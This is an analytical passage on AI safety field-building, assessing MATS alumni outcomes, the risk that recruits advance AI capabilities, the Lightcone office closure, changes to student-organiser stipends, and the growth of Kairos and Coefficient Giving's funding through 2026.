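Judging by its alumni figures, most people who got into MATS found work. In a survey of its first four programmes, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave more details, 64% had accepted an offer. Hobbhahn had hoped that at least half of MATS participants would get jobs immediately. In 2024, 49% of respondents had alignment or control jobs, but some of them had finished the programme two years earlier.

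These figures exclude the applicants MATS rejected, who were part of Hobbhahn's concern. Kidd wrote that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, and that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find anything better. MATS also cut its pay from $50 an hour to $40 before its summer 2023 programme to support more people, and then to $30 after 85% of surveyed alumni said they would accept that. Since MATS could cut pay by 40% and still reject most applicants, it did not need more of them.

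Mentors seem to have become less scarce. Kidd reported that 115 people applied to be mentors for MATS in summer 2025. Some were presumably not good enough, but plenty of researchers were apparently willing to supervise newcomers if a programme handled admissions and housing.

Employers began to complain more about particular gaps in experience. As the field grew, MATS stopped relying on a few people's sense of what safety teams needed, and in early 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. In late 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It then recommended that training programmes let people work on production software, place them directly in policy work, and use a standard form for mentors' evaluations. These measures would help candidates who lack a certain kind of experience or whom employers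 find hard to judge, but would do little to fix a shortage of candidates.

*AI safety undervalues founders* suggests that part of Hobbhahn's complaint still held. It argues that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of new organisations, and that their calls for proposals seem aimed at individual researchers even when founders can apply. By March 2026, Asya Bergal thought many of the latest hires at large safety organisations could do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. In a comment she published with her essay, Trevor Levin said the field was full of projects that needed a founder or a couple more great hires.

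Both sides could be right, because a person looking for a first research job cannot easily fill a vacancy for a founder or a senior manager. If founders are scarce, a programme that produces one founder may be worth more than one that produces 20 junior researchers. The founder would also create some of the jobs that junior researchers need.

Progress in AI has led to a new version of the objection. A reader of Bergal's essay thought that about half of the people who started in AI safety over the following year might never catch up with AI systems' research ability. That would be a reason to spend less on beginners. Asked a related question about how soon advanced AI might arrive, Bergal said that people, including some university students, often did useful work within a year of getting involved. She thought short timelines mattered mainly for programmes aimed at high-school students. Her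 reply answers the worry that recruits will arrive too late, but an AI system could still replace a student a year after they start doing useful work.

### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Hobbhahn worried that some people rejected by safety organisations would join capabilities teams at technology companies instead. A reader of Bergal's essay raised the same possibility for recruitment programmes in general.

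Another reader replied with a hypothetical example. If 10,000 people worked on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and MATS sent 500 more into each, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would fall from ten to seven. The reader considered an even split very pessimistic and cited the MATS survey, in which only 1.4% of respondents worked on capabilities.

In the example, one person adds 0.1% to the safety field but only 0.01% to the capabilities field. If equal percentage growth in the two fields cancels out, one new safety researcher offsets ten new capabilities researchers. But if 1% faster capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as 1% more safety work does good, one new safety researcher offsets only one.

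Another comment gave a less favourable ratio, citing career data on "our alumni" that showed eight people in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The writer was evidently at MATS, and probably Kidd, because the comment also revised an estimate from his 2023 post. The writer now thought that one median safety researcher might offset nearly 100 median capabilities researchers, but also considered ten reasonable. The 2023 estimate was five to ten, because MATS thought that safety had more easy problems left and that most capabilities researchers did pointless work such as image generation.

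The 1.4% and the 8:1 are hard to reconcile exactly, because the comment does not define its categories or say which years it covers. The 1.4% is one person out of 72, compared with 56 respondents in alignment work, a ratio of 56 to 1. Adding the two capabilities workers who replied late would raise the share to 4.1% and lower the ratio to about 19 to 1, but Kidd thought this misleading, since other late replies would still be missing.

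People who did not reply could explain the rest of the gap. If the 8:1 ratio applied to all of the roughly 157 alumni of the first four programmes, and 80% of them worked in safety, about 16 would work on capabilities. Three such alumni answered the survey, so the other 13 would be among the 83 people who never replied, or about one in six of them. That is plausible, since people who have left for capabilities work have less reason to answer a safety programme's questionnaire. Kidd had said that MATS was separately looking up where each of its alumni worked because the survey was incomplete, and the 8:1 ratio may come from that search.

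The categories are also imprecise. MATS lists one of the three capabilities workers on Anthropic's pretraining team, which runs the first and largest stage of training a model. Another was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

At 8:1, the break-even point is easy to calculate:

Net benefit = 8 × offset − 1

The result is negative only if one capabilities researcher does more harm than eight safety researchers do good, which corresponds to an offset below 1/8. The lowest MATS estimate of the offset is five, 40 times that threshold.

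The real margin could be much smaller. The estimates of the offset are for a median capabilities researcher, and someone who trains models at a leading AI company probably matters far more. MATS would do net harm once a typical alumnus in capabilities did as much damage as 40 median researchers if the offset is five, or 800 if it is 100. Forty is high but not absurd if most capabilities research is pointless.

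The 8:1 ratio also describes where alumni work, not what MATS changed. If seven of the eight safety researchers would have entered the field anyway, but the capabilities researcher would not have worked in AI at all, the programme has added one of each and breaks even if one safety researcher offsets one capabilities researcher. MATS argued in 2023 that most participants would probably have worked in AI anyway, because the median participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. If that is true of everyone who went into capabilities, the programme added no capabilities researchers and may have diverted some people away from capabilities work.

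Another reader thought the larger risk came from people in safety jobs. Work that makes today's models more reliable also makes them more useful, and it may not help with much more capable systems. On that view, some of the eight safety researchers should be counted as advancing capabilities. If each safety researcher offsets one capabilities researcher, the benefit disappears once about 44% of the eight (7/16) are counted that way. If each offsets ten, it disappears at about 90%. The reader no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument, but knew people who did.

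There is evidence about how many MATS alumni work on capabilities, but nobody has measured the offset. MATS's estimates of it rose from between five and ten to nearly 100 in three years, and the comment gives no data to explain the change. Net harm from MATS seems unlikely on these numbers, but they are little evidence about programmes that have not tracked their alumni.

### Did the movement create the AI companies?

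A commenter on Bergal's essay objected more broadly that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves, loosely speaking, results of efforts to interest people in existential risk. The commenter thought that capacity building had probably done much more harm than good so far if the companies counted among its results, though it was not clear that they should.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with equally indirect benefits, namely a long public record of taking the danger seriously for altruistic reasons and a community that others consult about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration, but he also found it plausible that the overall effect had been strongly negative.

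Bergal agreed with his reasoning but was more optimistic about the result. She thought that without the movement, AI would not have developed slowly enough to give society much more time to prepare, and people would have understood the dangers less. She also expected any acceleration from new programmes to be much smaller than in the past, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons.

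Both replies depend on a guess about how the AI industry would otherwise have developed over more than a decade, which is much harder to judge than one person's career. The charge is also only weakly connected to the surge, since even Anthropic, the youngest of the three companies, started too early for the surge to have prepared its founders. Hobbhahn mentioned a direct link between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, which received a large grant early on and later became one of the main developers of advanced AI, but a grant to an organisation is little evidence of the effect of student groups or courses.

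### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone announced in *Open and Welcome Thread February 2023* (2023) that it would close the shared office it had run in Berkeley since August 2021. One reason for the closure was the belief that the community had helped to speed up AI. Lightcone had planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, but Habryka decided to close it instead so that the team could reconsider its relationship with the wider community.

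The office had been popular. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used it, including guests and people who came for parties. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and staff time cost roughly $75,000 a year. Over 20 months, that would total about $2.3 million, or $3,900 to $4,700 for each person who used it.

In March, Lightcone published internal messages from January in which Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained their thinking. Habryka wrote that people worried about advanced AI had been responsible for a very substantial part of the progress towards it, and that a lot of alignment research looked to him suspiciously like capabilities research. He thought the community should probably try to delay AI development, even if this led to conflict with the companies. Many people in the field had also told him they found it hard to think clearly in their current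 social environment.

Some readers did not see how these problems related to the office. One asked why the community's influence on the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, was a reason to close the office in 2023, and wanted examples of harm from the previous six months or from the office itself. Another did not see how the office worsened several of the listed problems, but found the points about capabilities research and clear thinking among the most convincing.

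The request for examples was reasonable. Lightcone had keycard data showing how many people came each week, but attendance does not show whether they thought less clearly there or moved into capabilities work. Habryka evidently took his doubts seriously, since he gave up a busy project that his own organisation had built. But the decision still reflects the judgement of the people who ran the office, and they had no comparison with similar researchers who worked elsewhere.

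### Student groups and independent judgement

Student groups faced similar criticism. Rosenfeld had warned in 2022 that generous funding could make students less critical of the ideas they promoted. In August 2023 Dave Banerjee, who had resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group, criticised university groups for poor standards of reasoning, said that retreats could be manipulative, and argued that paying organisers might do harm. He based his account mostly on Columbia and on conversations with organisers elsewhere. The subject had already drawn attention outside the movement that July, when the Washington Post reported on how wealthy donors were funding AI safety groups at Stanford and other elite universities.

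Banerjee's criticism carries some weight because organisers see things that visitors do not, and he had less reason than a funded organiser to defend the programme. But one former president's account cannot show how common the problems were among groups at more than 100 places. The loss of trust in the movement's leaders after FTX collapsed was a reaction to a fraud, so it does not show whether student stipends or retreats did harm.

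Critics also worried that rapid growth would dilute the field with people who had not thought for themselves. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo made this argument against "mass movement building", while the leading AI companies then doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a company can tell new employees what to work on, but a research field that does not yet know how to solve its main problem depends more on newcomers who question the current approach.

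MATS described several precautions in 2023. One month into the in-person programme, participants had to submit a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how the work would help. MATS mixed people from different research areas in its housing and discussion groups, invited speakers who disagreed with one another, and told participants to learn their mentors' views without deferring to them. Several participants had changed mentors when their interests diverged, which suggests that at least some did not simply follow their original mentor. MATS gave no measure of whether participants became more independent thinkers.

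MATS also took a different view of pay from Open Philanthropy, which had raised student organisers' pay hoping to attract better people. Kidd thought that AI safety programmes should pay less than internships at technology companies, because someone who gives up salary is more likely to share the programme's aims. Lower pay would discourage people who come mainly for the money, but also those who cannot afford to earn less, such as the parents and established professionals Hobbhahn wanted to attract.

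Programmes can't easily respond to much of the criticism because critics rarely name anyone. One defender of community builders complained that people shared jokes and general warnings about movement building without saying which activities were bad or what they would accept instead.

### Habryka's rule for telling good programmes from bad

In his 2026 comments under Bergal's essay, Habryka wrote that he thought some capacity-building work was predictably extremely good and some predictably extremely bad, and that the bad work undermined what the good work had achieved. When a reader asked how to tell them apart, he had no precise test, but his best short answer was to look at the incentives people face in the positions they end up in. He thought a programme was probably harmful if it mostly sent people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for gaining power themselves.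 He thought it was probably good if their main incentive was to help others understand what is happening, with some concern for accuracy.

Bergal partly agrees. She says capacity building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting important ideas, alienating potential allies and giving influence to people who make the field worse. She also thinks it makes sense to judge programmes individually, so someone can be sceptical of some and enthusiastic about others. But she expects most projects run by thoughtful, well-informed people to be very positive. Her best guess is that the past work of groups concerned with catastrophic risk has also been very positive, even after counting Sam Bankman-Fried's actions against it.

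Under Habryka's rule, a career that funders count as a success can instead count as harmful. Bergal cites Gabriel Wu's alignment job at OpenAI as an example of high-impact work. Someone applying the rule would first ask whether OpenAI rewards its alignment researchers for making its models more powerful, and might judge the same career harmful. MATS counts roughly 80% of its alumni as working in safety or security, but that group includes people at AI companies, so a funder who accepts the rule cannot treat the figure as a success rate.

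Habryka said he would be happy to register predictions about which classes of work would turn out well, though he expected organisations within each class to vary a great deal. To check such predictions, evaluators would have to record what alumni do in their jobs as well as where they work.

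## What funders changed, 2024 to 2026

When Open Philanthropy raised student organisers' pay in 2022, Zabel called it an experiment worth trying for a few years. It ended the experiment for undergraduates in December 2024, when Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that the University Organizer Fellowship would stop taking new applications for undergraduate stipends at the end of the month, whatever kind of group the student ran. Effective altruism groups would also have to go to CEA for all their funding, as they had before 2022.

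Open Philanthropy would still fund food, retreats and sometimes an office for AI safety groups, and would keep paying non-students who organised these groups full-time. In January 2025 Rose added that graduate students could still get stipends, except in effective altruism groups. He thought paying them was less unusual than paying undergraduates, and that their time was worth more on average.

### The evidence on stipends

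Open Philanthropy had surveyed the organisers it paid, who said on average that the stipends had made them more motivated and effective and had led them to work longer hours. Some would not have organised without the money. Rose called the effect substantive but not enormous. In the same surveys, organisers often said that other students viewed the stipends mildly or moderately negatively, or that they themselves avoided the subject for fear of such a reaction. Rose noted that student groups in other fields seldom pay undergraduates for part-time organising.

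He found the decision difficult. Organisers already had to explain unusual ideas, and he didn't want them to have to defend their pay as well. He cited a 2022 essay against free spending by Rosenfeld, who had since joined Open Philanthropy.

Rose gave no figures or response rate for the surveys. Organisers had an interest in keeping their stipends, so their criticisms of the stipends are more convincing than their praise. But they were reporting other people's opinions, and nobody had asked the students who stayed away. The surveys also didn't settle whether higher pay produced more very strong groups, as Zabel had hoped, because organisers' estimates of their own hours and effectiveness are weak evidence of that.

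Longer hours can also be expensive, because a funder pays for all the hours and not just the extra ones:

Cost per added hour = hourly pay × hours paid ÷ hours added

Suppose an organiser would work 300 hours a year unpaid and 450 hours at $24 an hour. The stipend costs $10,800 and buys 150 additional hours, at $72 each. For a student who could not organise at all without pay, every hour is additional and costs $24. This difference is a good argument for a compromise that a reader called Jason suggested: keeping stipends for students in financial need and capping them at normal campus wages.

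The decision also made it possible to measure the effect of stipends, because graduates kept theirs. For example, if undergraduates' hours fell by 30% the following year and graduates' by 10%, the loss of pay would account for roughly 20 percentage points of the undergraduates' decline. Most existing stipends ran until the summer of 2025, so any effect should have appeared that autumn.

### The argument about appearances

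Oliver Habryka of Lightcone objected that Open Philanthropy was choosing a less cost-effective option to look frugal. He thought this would make organisers' job harder. They had been able to defend their pay as cost-effective, but would now have to explain that the funder had given it up because people found it strange, even though it made sense by the group's own principles. Habryka expected people to respect consistent principles more, so he thought the decision would lose the movement more respect in the long run than the stipends had.

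Zach Stein-Perlman called this circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy had compromised its principles only if it believed the change would do less good overall, side effects included, and it evidently did not believe that. Habryka replied that the same reasoning could excuse telling people almost anything that led them to act better. He also disliked that the benefit to the group's reputation depended on new students not understanding cost-effectiveness, which the group was supposed to teach them.

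Another reader, David T, questioned whether paid organisers had been more cost-effective in the first place, since any extra work they do compared with volunteers may not justify the expense. An organiser's main job is to attract students, so if pay makes the group less attractive, that should count against paying organisers. Habryka acknowledged that he was inferring Open Philanthropy's view, partly from staff who had told him that university groups beat most other grants by a substantial margin.

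David T's argument is stronger, because a funder that pays for recruitment has to count the people it puts off. But Open Philanthropy did not publish an estimate of how many students the stipends had put off or how much work the groups would lose, so outsiders can't tell whether it weighed the two correctly.

Rose said that neither change reflected a new view of the value of student groups. He said older data and newer evaluations suggested that groups often had a large effect on which jobs graduates took, but he gave no numbers. He handed effective altruism groups to CEA because funding them takes a lot of energy and CEA already advised their organisers and ran retreats for them.

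### What CEA took over

CEA agreed to pay the groups' expenses but, for the time being, not their part-time organisers. It lacked the staff to run a stipend scheme and accepted that stipends had drawbacks, though it thought they could be valuable alongside other support. It had already taken over funding two full-time organisers that summer. CEA also set amounts for particular expenses, whereas Open Philanthropy had let groups spend more freely.

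One organiser replied that a part-time grant had mattered most in getting their group started. They ran the group alone, and without the grant they would probably have needed a job to cover living costs. They feared that without stipends, only well-off students could lead groups.

A reader guessed that few applicants were in that position. Another cited a survey of 10,000 British students in which 56% of full-time undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week. Open Philanthropy's organiser grants had usually covered a similar amount of time, at most 15 hours a week. Many organisers would therefore have to run a group alongside a job instead of being paid to run it. Joris Pijpers, who led CEA's work with university groups, agreed that some people would stop organising and said the important question was how many.

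### Kairos and paid mentoring

In the summer of 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded the year before to bring people into the field. Open Philanthropy again said its view of student groups had not changed, but it now thought organisers did better with more active support than it had given them.

Kairos combined money with mentoring in its Pathfinder Fellowship. It said groups would get about as much money as before and face a similar entry standard. Most would get a card with a spending limit instead of a payment into the organiser's bank account, which makes spending easier to track. Organisers who didn't need mentoring could apply for money alone.

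Most of the mentors organise other groups. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* asks them to hold three weekly one-hour calls with their mentee, then meet about once a month. They receive $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. In autumn 2025, Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos. Giving each fellow a mentor would cost at most $26,000 a semester, less than the roughly $50,000 that Open Philanthropy had spent on the average university over two years.

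CEA made the opposite choice for the professional effective altruism groups it funds in cities and countries. CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (2026) explains that grants will continue under EA Funds, which joined CEA in 2025, but regular check-ins and most other support will end. CEA had concluded that most of the programme's impact came from the money. It could not find a model to copy because the best groups all worked differently and depended heavily on their leaders. The support also took too much of a small team's time.

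Some of the groups had asked for more guidance, and CEA expected that ending it would make good leaders somewhat harder to recruit and keep. One reader suspected measurability bias, which Zabel had worried about in 2022. The reader thought that the most successful leaders provide both encouragement and accountability, which are hard to count or expand.

The two decisions may be consistent, since a 20-year-old running a reading group probably needs more help than a professional with a salary. Neither organisation has published a comparison of groups with and without mentoring. Kairos is better placed to make one because some of its groups receive only money, but it would have to account for those groups tending to have more experienced organisers.

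### What Kairos reported in 2026

A year after the handover, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Kairos $50 million for two years. That is more than eight times the total recommended through the University Organizer Fellowship from 2022 to April 2024, but the money is for much more than student groups. Kairos also runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs beginners with research mentors, has taken over the Global Challenges Project's workshops, and plans to start an incubator for new organisations.

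Kairos (2026) reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, many of whom presumably came with the groups Open Philanthropy handed over. Even so, Pathfinder seems to have grown without undergraduate stipends, which suggests that plenty of students will organise AI safety groups unpaid. This growth doesn't show that they work as many hours as paid organisers or run equally good groups.

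Kairos also found about 80 people who started full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants' current jobs, and staff checked each case. Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers, because its programmes reach people early, many of the 80 had been in no other programme, and surveys before and after the programmes supported this conclusion. But it did not say how many participants it searched for, so a conversion rate cannot be calculated, and it had no comparison group.

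The new grant sets a much higher standard. If a funder is willing to pay $100,000 for each person added to the field, Kairos would need to add 500 people to justify $50 million. That is more than six times the 80 it found in its first two years, even if all 80 entered the field because of Kairos. Some of the money will go to incubating organisations and other projects that a count of careers misses, so 500 is not a fair target for the whole grant, but it gives an idea of how much Kairos has to grow to remain as good a use of money as it was when it had three employees.

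SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos said the number of strong applicants had also risen, though more slowly than the total. With so many applicants, additional money seems more useful for selecting, teaching and placing them than for advertising to more students.

Kairos now also estimates that its most promising young recruits become useful in five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to estimate. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, with more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. The new estimate probably exaggerates the speed because it covers only the recruits Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Kairos was also only about two years old, so it could not yet have seen anyone take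 three years.

Readers were mostly enthusiastic, but one worried that Kairos was starting too many things at once and overestimating how clearly it could tell success from failure in each. Another warned about growing too fast and advised Kairos to be ready to dismiss people afterwards. Kairos had grown from 3 people to 12 since January and was aiming for 18 by the end of the year.

### Recruitment against research

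Coefficient Giving now spends much more on recruitment than it did during the surge. Bergal reports that the capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. In early 2026 the team had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building grants | about $60 million | over $150 million |
| Staff early the following year | 4 | 11 |
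| Grants per staff member | about $15 million | about $14 million |
| Scope | All longtermist fields | Mostly AI |

The comparison is rough because the team's job has changed. Its largest grantees now include MATS, which Open Philanthropy used to classify under AI risk, so some of the increase comes from moving programmes between budgets. But a larger share of the team's funding now goes to AI, so funding for AI safety recruitment may have grown by more than the two and a half times that the totals suggest.

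Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving across all causes rose by more than half in 2025 alone. Its technical AI safety team also made over $150 million of grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, so recruitment and technical research got similar amounts. The larger recruitment budget therefore doesn't show that Coefficient Giving has come to prefer recruitment to research.

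Bergal herself favors capacity building more strongly. When she joined in 2021, she split her time equally between technical grants and capacity building. She later moved entirely to capacity building, partly because she thought that team was several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. She now thinks that opportunities in technical research are significantly better than in 2021, but that people still greatly underrate capacity building.

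Bergal's view is compatible with similar budgets for recruitment and research. A funder should stop adding money to recruitment when the next dollar would do more good in research, even if earlier recruitment dollars did far more. For example, the first $100 million of recruitment grants could do five times as much good as the first $100 million of research grants, while the next $50 million does no more good in recruitment than in research. Bergal was also deciding where to work, so she compared what two teams achieved, and a small team can achieve a great deal per person without achieving more per dollar.

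Bergal acknowledges that the multiplier argument depends on how good someone's own research would have been and how easily they can recruit people of similar talent. Most of her evidence, including the 2023 survey, concerns recruiting, and she relies on intuition for the comparison with research. Someone who does the work of five typical researchers should recruit full-time only if this adds more than five typical researchers over a career.

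Bergal asked several people outside her team for their opinions. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, described Redwood and MATS as two philosophies for getting more technical research done. Redwood employs researchers itself, while MATS trains people who mostly go on to work elsewhere. He thought it was very unclear which was better, but he found MATS "at the very least competitive" and was glad that much of the research it had helped produce existed. He said a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days would have been badly wrong.

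Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people undervalue capacity building but wanted researchers to do more of it themselves. He thinks research and capacity building support each other. The trade-off is easier to judge than a choice between whole careers. A researcher who spends a tenth of the year mentoring loses a tenth of a year's research, so the mentoring is worthwhile if it leads others to do more than that much equally good work. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to do capacity building and plans to do a good deal of it himself.

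These opinions come from a friendly group, since Bergal chose whom to quote and Redwood also depends on Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the same funder. Shlegeris's praise still carries some weight, because he was praising an alternative to his own organisation. But Redwood has hired people through MATS and ran the MLAB and REMIX bootcamps, so it has never been purely a research organisation, and some of its output also results from recruitment.

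A reader of Bergal's essay thought the comparison used the wrong measure. In this reader's view, very little of the good that AI safety workers do comes from research, and most comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the danger. If so, a funder that judges recruits by their papers will undervalue those who become writers or advise governments, and will overvalue grants for technical research.

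### Good Ventures and Lightcone

Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, withdrew from some areas in 2024, including research on whether digital minds could matter morally. It did so to concentrate on fewer strategies that would take less energy. Rose said that it was not withdrawing from university groups, and that its wish for a simpler portfolio was only indirectly connected to the handover to CEA.

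JWS, a commenter on Rose's announcement, wrote that the new priorities seemed to rule out any funding for Lightcone. JWS did not know the people involved, but described a continuing conflict between Lightcone and the funder, and thought that Dustin Moskovitz did not want to be associated with some of the people and beliefs that Lightcone's norms supported.

Lightcone had done fairly well in Open Philanthropy's own 2023 survey, where 15 of the 329 respondents named it among their four main influences, 12 of them for the LessWrong forum. The Atlas Fellowship got fewer than half as many mentions. If JWS was right, the donor's concerns about time and reputation mattered more here than evidence about careers. This limits what other funders can learn from the withdrawals, because a grant can end when the donor no longer wants to be responsible for it, even if it was producing researchers at a good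 price.

### Larger grants and a shortage of founders

Spending accelerated again in 2026. In the spring, Coefficient Giving expected to allocate around $1 billion that year to AI safety and the prevention of catastrophic biological risks. It described itself as acutely short of staff and was trying to hire at least ten more grantmakers and senior generalists.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it made most of its largest grants for catastrophic risks, those over $20 million, in 2026. The biggest AI safety grant it had made was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, to expand alignment research. That grant for direct work was about as large as the capacity-building team's total giving in 2025.

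Coefficient Giving also shortened its investigations to make decisions faster, and encouraged the organisations it trusted to spend more on computing power and salaries. This resembles Zabel's 2022 policy, but the grants are now much larger. A mistaken grant of $160 million would cost as much as thousands of mistaken student stipends.

Funders have changed whom they want to recruit more than they have changed the pace. In 2023 Hobbhahn complained that the field trained researchers without creating organisations to employ them. In April 2026 Kairos argued that generalists, people who can run projects, organisations and events, had replaced researchers as the largest shortage. That summer it ran a three-month residency for generalists with Constellation. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes residents who organised workshops for professionals changing careers, supported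 university groups, or worked as chiefs of staff at new organisations.

MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 programme and began running three programmes a year. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. One of Bergal's readers suggested going further and insuring capable people who try to start a recruitment project. If the project failed and they could not find another decent job, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. This would cost at most $300,000 per person, but the reader expected most people to find work within months.

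Some of the new founders will themselves recruit and train others. In 2022 Zabel was unsure whether the movement was already training too many community builders. The returns on programmes that train recruiters are even harder to estimate, because errors multiply. A funder might estimate that a residency makes someone 30 percentage points more likely to become a successful recruiter, and that each such recruiter adds five researchers to the field, for a total of 1.5 researchers per resident. If both estimates are twice the true values, the total is less than 0.4.

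Much of the future funding depends on the AI industry. One of Bergal's readers expected Anthropic's employees to donate so much that the field would be short of good people and projects rather than money, which would be a reason to train people now. Stan wrote in September that the next wave of funding depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Anthropic had listed its shares by late November.

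In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted had got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that such a fall would hit most of the field's donors at once, because he thought Moskovitz and others, like the companies' employees, had much of their wealth tied to AI.

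Another person Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth far less if AI stalled. That may be true of the research, but organisations that have doubled or tripled their staff would still have to pay them or lay them off, as FTX's grantees had to in 2022.
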